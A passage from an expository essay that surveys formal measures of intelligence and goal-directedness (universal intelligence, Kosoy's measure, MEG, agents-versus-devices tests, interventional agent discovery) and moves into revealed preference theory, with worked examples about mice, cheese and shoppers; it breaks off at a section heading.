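Legg and Hutter apply the measure to several agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight, though it plays extremely well. A simple program that records how much reward each action has earned, and takes the best one nine times in ten, scores higher because it can exploit regularities in many environments. It still misses many others. Suppose an agent on a playground slide earns a small reward for resting at the bottom and a larger one for sliding down. A program that looks only at the next reward will usually rest, since climbing earns nothing. Over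 two steps, however, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. A program that looks two steps ahead will climb and slide, and it scores higher on the measure.

These rankings are reasonable if one wants to measure general ability. But Deep Blue ranks low because chess has a low weight, and it would probably come first for someone who gave chess half the total weight.

The weights also determine which goals count. Each environment's program specifies what earns a reward, so "the mouse is fed for finding cheese" and "the mouse is fed for going left" are different environments. Universal intelligence therefore combines the choice of ordering and the choice of input distribution in a single set of weights. Suppose the only two environments are "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right", and their shortest descriptions take 10 and 12 bits. The left-hand environment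 then counts four times as much, as if q were 0.8, and the left-turner beats the mouse with a cold.

The weights fall so fast that environments with short descriptions dominate. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper on comparing such agents, criticises this weighting, pointing out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest.

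No program can compute the exact score, because none can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by generating random programs that describe environments, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. A tester could instead work through the programs from short to long, but would then have to reset the agent after each test so that it couldn't learn their order.

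### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the formal theory, on the reference machine that runs it. If "cheese on the right" took 10 bits in another language and "cheese on the left" took 12, the effective q would drop from 0.8 to 0.2, and the mouse with a cold would now beat the left-turner by 0.7 to 0.2.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large.

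In one constructed environment, the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 0.999 of the total weight and leaves 0.001 for the usual mixture of all environments. Every agent's score is then above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action, however capable it is afterwards.

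Changing the machine can give a low score even to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises universal intelligence by definition, though no computer can run it. Suppose AIXI uses the original machine, and the new machine makes AIXI's first action lead to hell. AIXI then scores at most 0.001 on the new machine, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes.

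Changing the machine can alter a program's length only up to a fixed limit, but this limit gives little protection here because weights depend exponentially on length. A difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, so reducing the usual environments to 0.001 of the total is equivalent to adding only about 10 bits to each of their descriptions.

A predictor can recover from a bad starting assumption because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI uses a machine on which any departure from some fixed policy very probably leads to hell, it will follow that policy as long as the expected rewards don't fall too low. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task is to guess a sequence of bits, and the fixed policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI copies this policy and so does worse than it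 would by guessing at random.

The obvious defence is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. One proposed definition relied on a stable set of probabilities based on how easily machines simulate one another, but no such set exists. Another proposal requires that the chosen machine and a standard one can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. The rule would also give little protection in the heaven-and-hell case, because the environment is simple to describe and the usual programs become only about 10 bits longer.

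These results rule out a general guarantee that the choice of machine doesn't matter. They don't show that switching between ordinary programming languages changes how ordinary agents rank, and Legg and Hutter report that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. A tester could calculate approximate scores in several languages and report only the rankings that hold in all of them.

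Universal intelligence also fails to separate skill from memory. An agent could look up its first k actions in a table, worked out by someone else, that lists what AIXI would do after every possible history, and then act arbitrarily. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a table that covers ten steps brings the agent's score within 1/1,024 of AIXI's, whichever universal machine is used to define both AIXI and the score.

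Agents can be compared without weighting the environments, by calling one better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this standard if the list contains every computable environment. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first policy's choice at the point where they first differ and punishes the second's, and another environment does the reverse. The cheese-seeker is therefore not better than the left-turner in this sense, because some computable environment feeds mice for going left.

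### Letting the policy determine the test

Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence doesn't require the observer to fix a goal or a set of situations in advance. It looks for the goal and the beliefs about the world under which a policy is most impressive, and deducts a charge for how complicated they are. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a belief ζ about the environment such that every policy that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, has a complexity of at least

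C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

C(U) is the complexity of the goal. ζ₀ is a standard belief that gives more probability to simple environments, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far the belief being considered departs from it. Suppose the goal takes 50 bits, the divergence is 150 bits, and the shortest program that does as well as π takes 1,000 bits. Then g is 1,000 − 50 − 150 = 800 bits. If a 200-bit program did as well, g would be zero.

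This is close to Yudkowsky's measure with whole policies as the outcomes. If the baseline draws each policy with a probability that halves for every extra bit of complexity, the chance of doing at least as well as π is roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program that does so. π's optimisation power is then roughly L. Goal-directed intelligence subtracts the penalties for the goal and the belief. Kosoy recommends subtracting a penalty for the goal when comparing scores for different goals. Otherwise a complicated goal can raise the score by itself, because any program that pursues it must contain a description of it, so fewer short programs can match the policy.

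The penalty for the goal's complexity keeps goals written to fit the behaviour from scoring highly. "Do exactly what π does" takes about as many bits as π itself, so its score is near zero. A commenter objected that any policy can be turned into such a goal with few extra bits, which seemed to mean that a policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived goal, but that some policies also fit goals far shorter than the policy, and those goals give the high scores.

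Brute force creates a different difficulty, because "try every plan and choose the best one for this goal" is a very short program, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Kosoy therefore included the time and memory needed to prepare a policy and to run it. Kosoy used the logarithm of each time, so that searching through all strings of n bits counts about as much as writing the right n bits into the program. Kosoy later concluded that a version that leaves out time and memory also works, because the standard belief ζ₀ is impossible to compute.

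According to Kosoy, changing the reference machine changes goal-directed intelligence by at most a constant number of bits, whereas it can change universal intelligence from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If no program can match a policy under some goal and belief, the policy's goal-directed intelligence is infinite on every machine. The constant still matters for simple processes, such as turning left or turning towards a smell, because their programs are so short that the choice of machine could outweigh any difference between the mice.

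However, the penalty for beliefs seems too low in Kosoy's formulation. Suppose a machine presses keys in a jumbled order, copied from a table of a million bits. Suppose also that a belief assigns half its weight to ζ₀ and half to a world that gives full reward for exactly this sequence and the lowest reward forever after any deviation. This belief's divergence from ζ₀ is at most 1 bit, however long the table is. A policy that departs from the table while the rewards are still coming loses more in that world than it could gain in the others, so any policy that does as well as the machine must contain almost the whole table. The machine would therefore score nearly a million bits, even though its key presses serve no purpose.

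Counting the full description of the belief against the score would remove this credit, because the belief contains the table. The version that counts computation could still give high scores after that change, since finding good actions can take far more computation than stating a goal and describing the world.

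## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, argued that people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. People taking what he called the intentional stance predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whereas people taking the physical stance use the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

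The physical stance works better for a falling stone. Orseau, McGill and Legg note in *Agents and Devices* (2018) that saying the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. Their contrasting example is the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only maps board positions to moves, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. Saying that it wants to win at Go is far shorter and predicts a good deal of what it does.

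Optimisation power scores an outcome, whereas goal-directedness measures how much better we can predict behaviour by supposing a goal. Measuring goal-directedness therefore requires a record of behaviour, but the goal can be a guess, or one of many guesses.

### The mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time.

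One first chooses a decision variable, here the mouse's move, and a target variable, here whether the mouse gets the cheese. The supposed goal is a utility function of the target variable, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out what behaviour the goal predicts. A mouse can want cheese but be bad at finding it, so MEG allows for every level of competence. For each attainable expected utility, it takes the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This mouse's expected utility is 0.6. A mouse could attain that by always finding cheese on the left and finding it 60 per cent of the time on the right. But a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on both sides does equally well and is more random, so MEG uses that policy to avoid assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it achieves it.

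For a single decision d in situation s, the most random policies all have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over every available move d′. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the mouse chooses the better move. With utilities of +1 and −1, the odds of going towards the cheese are e^(2β) to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 therefore require β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

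Each of these policies is then a predictor, scored by the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the mouse did. MEG uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The best predictor for this mouse is the one with β = ln 2, and its score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Finally, subtracting the score of random guessing, ln ½ or −0.69, gives the mouse an MEG of 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best predictor has an infinite β and assigns probability 1 to the mouse's choice. It scores 0, so the MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

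MEG measures only how well the goal predicts behaviour. The lopsided mouse that never misses on the left also scores 0.19 nats, although someone who knew about its weaker side could predict its behaviour better.

The mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats equals 0.28 bits, the same value the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure gives for raising the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The two measures agree because, for a single decision, MEG is the smallest departure from random choice that gives the same expected utility.

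For a sequence of decisions, the logarithms are added together. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It works backwards from the last decision to find the most random policy for a given β, then compares that policy's expected utility with the real policy's. It raises β if the real policy's expected utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so this procedure finds the best predictor, or approaches it when the best β is infinite.

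This procedure implies that, in a Markov decision process, MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility. For a fixed goal and environment, MEG ranks all better-than-random policies exactly as expected utility does. Unlike expected utility, MEG also provides a common scale for comparing different goals as explanations of the same behaviour.

When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The class can be every function of the target variables, or every function that a given neural network can represent. With a neural network, the search may stop at a local maximum, so the computed score is a lower bound on MEG.

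### Units, sign and size

Older methods fixed β at 1 and used the utility function directly, so the score depended on the units of utility. The 80 per cent mouse would score 0.17 nats with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.13 with +2 and −2, because the larger utilities predict a much more reliable mouse. MEG adjusts β, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score at 0.19. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change the score either.

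MEG also stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number, which reverses the goal. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a best β of −ln 2 and again scores 0.19 nats. The worst possible policy for a goal therefore scores as high as the best possible one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely the policy's performance is to be an accident, and missing the cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. They also suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed measure of this kind, where 1 means that a system makes full use of its capabilities, 0 means random performance, and negative values mean worse than random. The sign matters more for inferring an agent's preferences, because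 without it a goal and its opposite fit the same behaviour equally well.

MEG is never below zero, because random guessing is always one of the predictors. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of options at each decision, summed over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the uniquely best or uniquely worst policy for the goal.

Long tasks can therefore produce higher scores than short ones. Ten independent runs of the 80 per cent mouse give 1.93 nats in total, which is more than a single run of a perfect mouse but only 28 per cent of the maximum for ten runs. The total measures the amount of evidence for a goal, which grows with the length of the record. The share of the maximum is a closer measure of how reliably the mouse pursues the goal.

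The number of options, and therefore the score, depends on how one describes them. Suppose one counts walking away from the cheese and running away from it as separate moves. Random guessing is then right one time in three, and a perfect mouse's score rises from 0.69 to 1.10 nats. If one instead distinguishes walking towards the cheese from running towards it, the score of a mouse that always walks falls to 0.41, because a goal that concerns only the cheese can't predict whether the mouse will walk or run. Alex Mennen found this weakness in counting actions.

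A small sample inflates the score. MacDermott and colleagues describe the average over observed runs as an unbiased estimate, which is true for a predictor chosen in advance but not for one chosen because it fits those runs best. For example, a mouse that moves at random and has an even chance of finding the cheese on each run has only about a one-in-four chance of finding it exactly five times in ten runs. Any other result gives it a positive score, such as 0.08 nats per run for seven successes.

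Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different doubt with the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so every policy is optimal, and wandering looks the same as searching. MEG gives every policy zero here, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours remain equally directed at the cheese. This is correct but not a problem for MEG, because a score of zero means only that the behaviour gives no evidence of the goal.

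Their next example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how you model its choices. But as long as both moves have the same expected utility, the most random policy is random guessing, so the score is again zero.

### Two experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each step, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards. The agent receives a reward of +10 for each step in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

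In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but deviated from it at random with a frequency set by ε, which they raised from 0.1 to 0.9. They measured MEG for the environment's actual reward and also searched for the most predictive reward, using a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square. The table gives the scores in nats.

| ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
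| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The tiny rise in the known-goal score at the end could mean that the agent was doing slightly worse than random, since MEG doesn't distinguish between doing better and worse than random.

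The large gap between the columns at ε = 0.1 probably comes from the kind of mistakes the agent makes. MEG's predictors assign lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, but this agent deviates just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. The actual reward therefore predicts its behaviour poorly, while the neural network can find a reward under which those mistakes lose less.

In the second experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, while the goal grew from one square in the corner to two, three and then four squares.

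| Goal squares | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

An easier goal lowers the first score, as a simpler case shows. Suppose a courier always takes the same road out of eight. If only that road leads to the goal, the goal predicts the road exactly, and the score is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If four roads lead there, the goal doesn't predict which of the four the courier takes, so the score falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. These scores are 3 bits and 1 bit, which equal the courier's optimisation power if all eight roads would be equally likely without optimisation.

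The unknown-goal score doesn't fall, because a search over goals can pick "take that particular road", which still predicts the choice exactly. Similarly, in CliffWorld with four goal squares, the best policy still headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a reward for that part alone predicted its path better than the true reward did.

The known-goal score generally falls as the goal grows, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 between three squares and four. With one goal square, the unknown-goal average is lower than the known-goal score. An exact calculation could not produce this result if the network can represent the true reward, so the search can miss the best goal even on a grid of forty squares.

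The second experiment also shows how inferring a goal from behaviour can go wrong. The most predictive goal was narrower than the real one, because the agent had no reason to visit the other goal squares.

### What one measures and where

MEG averages over the situations the system meets, so it depends on the input distribution. If the cheese is on the left 50 per cent of the time, the mouse that always turns left has a MEG of zero for cheese. Its MEG rises to 0.37 nats if the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, and to 0.64 nats at 99 per cent. The mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time on either side scores 0.19 nats in all three cases, so the choice of inputs can reverse the ranking of the two mice here too.

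Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores, because MEG ignores what a policy would do in situations it never reaches. Suppose a robot enters a building, chooses between two equally good wings, and then makes twenty left-or-right turns. In the west wing it always turns towards the nearest charger, and in the east wing it turns at random. A robot that goes west scores 13.9 nats for reaching chargers and one that goes east scores zero, although their policies differ only in which wing they choose. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

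The choice of target variables matters as much. If the target is the arm of the maze that the mouse ends up in, the mouse that always turns left scores the full 0.69 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores zero when the cheese is on either side equally often, since it ends up in each arm half the time. If the target includes both the arm and the position of the cheese, both mice score the full 0.69 nats, and so does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

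In the extreme case, the target is the system's own actions. Any deterministic policy, meaning one without randomness, then gets the maximum score if the class of goals is rich enough to include "do exactly this in exactly these situations". The twitching robot, for example, gets the maximum score for the goal of twitching. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how well a language model pursues the text it produces would reveal little. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the target, while Yudkowsky and Kosoy penalise complicated goals instead.

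If a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its MEG may be low. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goals, and weaker still when the observer doesn't know which variables matter.

A high score may not identify the final goal either. Suppose a decision can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, and that knowing those variables makes the decision irrelevant to predicting the target. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the decision then scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. For example, if a company's actions today can affect next week's profits only through the state of the company tomorrow, they are at least as directed at tomorrow's state as at next week's profits. An observer can therefore detect a goal without waiting a week, but the score doesn't show what the company ultimately wants.

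### Agents, devices and random rewards

MEG compares a goal's predictions only with random guessing, so even the coin that always lands heads would get the maximum score for the goal of landing heads. Orseau and colleagues instead compare a goal's predictions with those of mechanical rules.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" starts with equal odds that a system is an "agent", which pursues a goal, or a "device", which responds to its inputs by rule, and updates those odds on the system's behaviour using Bayes' theorem. In the paper's experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent takes a shortest path to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes.

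The table shows how surprising each path is under the two hypotheses, in nats. Lower numbers indicate a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes balloon halfway, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
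| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of the verdicts agree with common sense, but the clumsy path is surprisingly stronger evidence for an agent than the direct path. The clumsy path favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct path. It is much longer, so it contains more evidence, much as ten runs of an unreliable mouse did.

The random path is classified as a device rather than an agent, by odds of about 12 to 1. But guessing each of the 100 moves at random would give a surprise of only 138.6 nats, so neither hypothesis explains the path. The comparison has to classify every system as an agent or a device, whereas MEG would give this path a score close to zero.

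The verdict also depends on which agents the observer considers. If these agents can't change their goals, the path that switches balloons has a surprise of 92.1 nats under the agent hypothesis, and the triangle is classified as a device. The experiment also included no agents with the goal of following walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

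*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does.

Suppose an agent can stay in its current room or move to the only other room at each step. There are four policies, so the first method produces each with probability 1/4. If rewards are attached to the rooms, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. The second method therefore produces "stay in A, leave B" half the time and "stay in B, leave A" the other half. Each of these policies scores 2, while "always stay" and "always leave" score 0. If rewards could be attached to moves instead, some would favour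 moving back and forth, so "always leave" would score above 0. The scores depend on the range of rewards considered, but calculating them doesn't require specifying a single goal.

Larger problems have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which method produced a given policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to the reward method, the score is p/(1 − p). In the example, p is 2/3 for a sensible policy, so the score is again 2.

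The test of the classifier used 10,000 random problems, each with ten states and four actions. Half were solved, and the rest were assigned random policies. The most useful feature was whether a policy chose actions that kept it in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that kept moving and could reach more states looked more goal-directed. Earlier work had linked the same features to power-seeking, the tendency to gain control over what can happen next. A neural network did no better than simple logistic regression, and combining the features raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

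These clues are reasonable on average across many goals, but they can be misleading for a particular goal. For example, a system whose goal is to stay where it is should stay there, but this classifier would count that as evidence against goal-directedness.

### Changing the world and watching the response

The left-turner's score for cheese could reach 0.64 nats because the experimenter rarely put the cheese on the right. The remedy is to move the cheese and see whether the mouse follows it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by this kind of test, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

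In their example, a mouse on ice starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by going right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if it has learned that the cheese has moved to the left and the ice has stayed the same.

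A rock that happens to block a pipe may be the perfect size to reduce the flow of water, but it fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that if a system makes only a single yes-or-no decision, its behaviour is too short for any goal to compress.

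Interventions can also distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it uses as a means. To test whether the mouse cares about its position, the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same in every square and then changes the ice. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about position only as a way to reach cheese. MEG can't make this distinction from ordinary behaviour when position is the only route to the cheese.

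The test has some odd consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Likewise, a trained AI program that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but its training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The result is less useful to someone who has only the finished program and wants to predict what it will do next.

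MacDermott and colleagues add that the method is theoretical and gives only a yes-or-no answer. It also requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", which set how the other variables behave. A modeller can draw essentially the same model of the mouse with or without these labels, but the method finds an agent only in the version with them.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest, for future work, combining the two approaches by calculating MEG while the experimenter varies the world. Suppose the cheese is on the left nine times in ten during the first week and one time in ten during the second. If each week is scored separately, the left-turner gets 0.37 nats in both, but its β changes from 1.10 to −1.10, which would mean it had switched from seeking cheese to avoiding it. If a single β must fit both weeks, the best β and the score are both zero. A mouse that follows the cheese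 still scores the full 0.69 nats. The score still depends on the inputs, because someone has to choose which changes to make and how often. But the experimenter has to state that choice, rather than leaving it to where the cheese usually happened to be.

### How much the observer contributes

Abel and colleagues argue that however much the measure is refined, an observer must first decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which one can treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include the whole neural network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and the best policy can change with the boundary. For MEG, moving the boundary changes which variables count as decisions.

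Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as a change. The cheese-seeker could be described as adaptive, because it turns left on some days and right on others, but it could equally be described as following a fixed rule, because it always responds to the same smell in the same way. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires something beyond the behaviour.

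This argument also applies to the interventional approach. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out what an agent values, their method labels the causes of that thing as the agent's goals instead. They also analyse a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions using advice from a "critic" that predicts rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a model with fewer variables contains a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

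Rajcic and Søgaard focus more on how finely one describes a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal, and the observed behaviour may fit both. The CliffWorld agent that ignored half of its goal region is an example. An experiment can distinguish any two of these goals, for example by offering the mouse protein without cheese, but no finite series of experiments can distinguish them all.

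Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. If the first moves away from it, the second must decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the rival expects the second mouse to do. The time that standard methods take to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits measurement in practice, but it doesn't show that the mice's goals depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

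MacDermott and colleagues think that anyone who could read the algorithm inside a neural network might learn which variables it pursues, and that this knowledge might hold up in new situations, but they consider the research too immature to rely on yet. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse might search only for something yellow, and whether the yellow thing is cheese depends on the mouse's surroundings. They also cite a study in which mouse brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal.

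Rajcic and Søgaard tested the idea by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then training a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against inferring goals from a network's internals, because raw weights are hard to compare between networks, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of program may explain the failure. Xu and Rivera had some success using a language model's internal activity instead of its weights.

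The case for frame-dependence is strongest against anyone who reports a single number without saying which variables, goals and situations it depends on. It is weaker as a claim that goals are only a matter of interpretation, because once the cheese moves, every observer will see the difference between the left-turner and the cheese-seeker. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions, but they would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in simulations where many agents interact.

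According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and if the agent maximises its utility perfectly in all of them. None of these conditions holds when someone watches a shopper choose between two brands of coffee.

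## Inferring preferences from choices between options

An observer who sees what a shopper buys and knows the shop's prices also knows what she could have bought instead. The economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of demand on this in 1938. Its main principle, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) describe it in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, is that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more reveals that she prefers the bundle she bought.

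Suppose that in January coffee costs 2 euros a scoop and tea costs 1 euro. A shopper spends 8 euros on 3 scoops of coffee and 2 of tea, written (3, 2). She could have bought (2, 3) for 7 euros, so her choice reveals that she prefers (3, 2). In February the prices are swapped. She again spends 8 euros, but now she buys (2, 3) when (3, 2) would have cost only 7, which reveals the opposite preference.

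Samuelson's weak axiom rules out direct reversals like this one. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to rule out longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both men assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat (1967) needed only a finite list of purchases, and Hal Varian (1982) named Afriat's condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

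Let xₜ be the bundle bought at time t, and let pₜ·x be the cost of any bundle x at that time's prices. Buying xₜ directly reveals a preference for it over xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ. Under GARP, if a chain of such preferences leads from xₜ to xₛ, the consumer never buys xₛ when xₜ is strictly cheaper. GARP allows two bundles to be equally good, which Houthakker's version didn't.

### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

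A shopper who always buys the best bundle she can afford, and for whom more is better, satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function makes every purchase at least as good as anything else the money could have bought. This function can be increasing, continuous and concave, which roughly means that each extra unit of a good is worth no more than the one before. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that purchases made under ordinary budgets therefore can't test these three properties, because any record that fits some sensible utility function also fits one that has all three.

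The theorem needs an assumption that more is better, or at least that some small change would always be an improvement. Without it, every record would pass, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Orderings written after the event have the same problem, and the assumption only partly removes it.

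The theorem also gives a way to look for the utilities. For each purchase, one needs a number uₜ for the utility of the bundle and a positive number λₜ for the value of an extra euro, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

In January the shopper's February bundle would have cost 1 euro less than the one she bought, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁. Likewise, u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive, so no suitable utility function exists.

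Suppose instead that she bought (2, 4) in January and (4, 2) in February. Each bundle costs 8 euros when she buys it and 10 at the other month's prices. She couldn't have afforded either bundle when she bought the other, so the record is consistent but doesn't reveal which she prefers. With both λ's equal to 1, the inequalities hold whether u₁ and u₂ are equal or either is greater by 1. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule that if purchases don't reveal one bundle to be at least as good as another, some preference that fits the record ranks the first below the second.

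Utility functions that fit the same purchases can predict different future ones. One function that fits these purchases multiplies the scoops of coffee by the scoops of tea. Another takes the smaller of 2c + t and c + 2t, where c is scoops of coffee and t is scoops of tea. Suppose coffee now rises to 3 euros a scoop, tea costs 1 euro and the shopper has 8 euros to spend. She should buy 1⅓ scoops of coffee and 4 of tea under the first function, but 8 scoops of tea and no coffee under the second. Her recorded purchases are consistent with both predictions, and with any other way of spending the 8 euros.

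If she has 10 euros, GARP does rule out 40 per cent of the possible purchases. She can then just afford the (2, 4) she bought in January, so GARP forbids her from buying more than 2 scoops of coffee and spending the rest on tea. Any such bundle would have cost less than 8 euros in January, when she turned it down for (2, 4).

*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes how such limits tighten as purchases accumulate. A single purchase is consistent with very different preferences, while a complete record over all prices and budgets would determine the preference ordering. Even that record would not reveal a utility function that determines choices between gambles. If utility is the product of the quantities of coffee and tea, cubing it leaves every choice in the shop unchanged but makes a gamble between a large bundle and a small one far more attractive.

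### How badly a record fails

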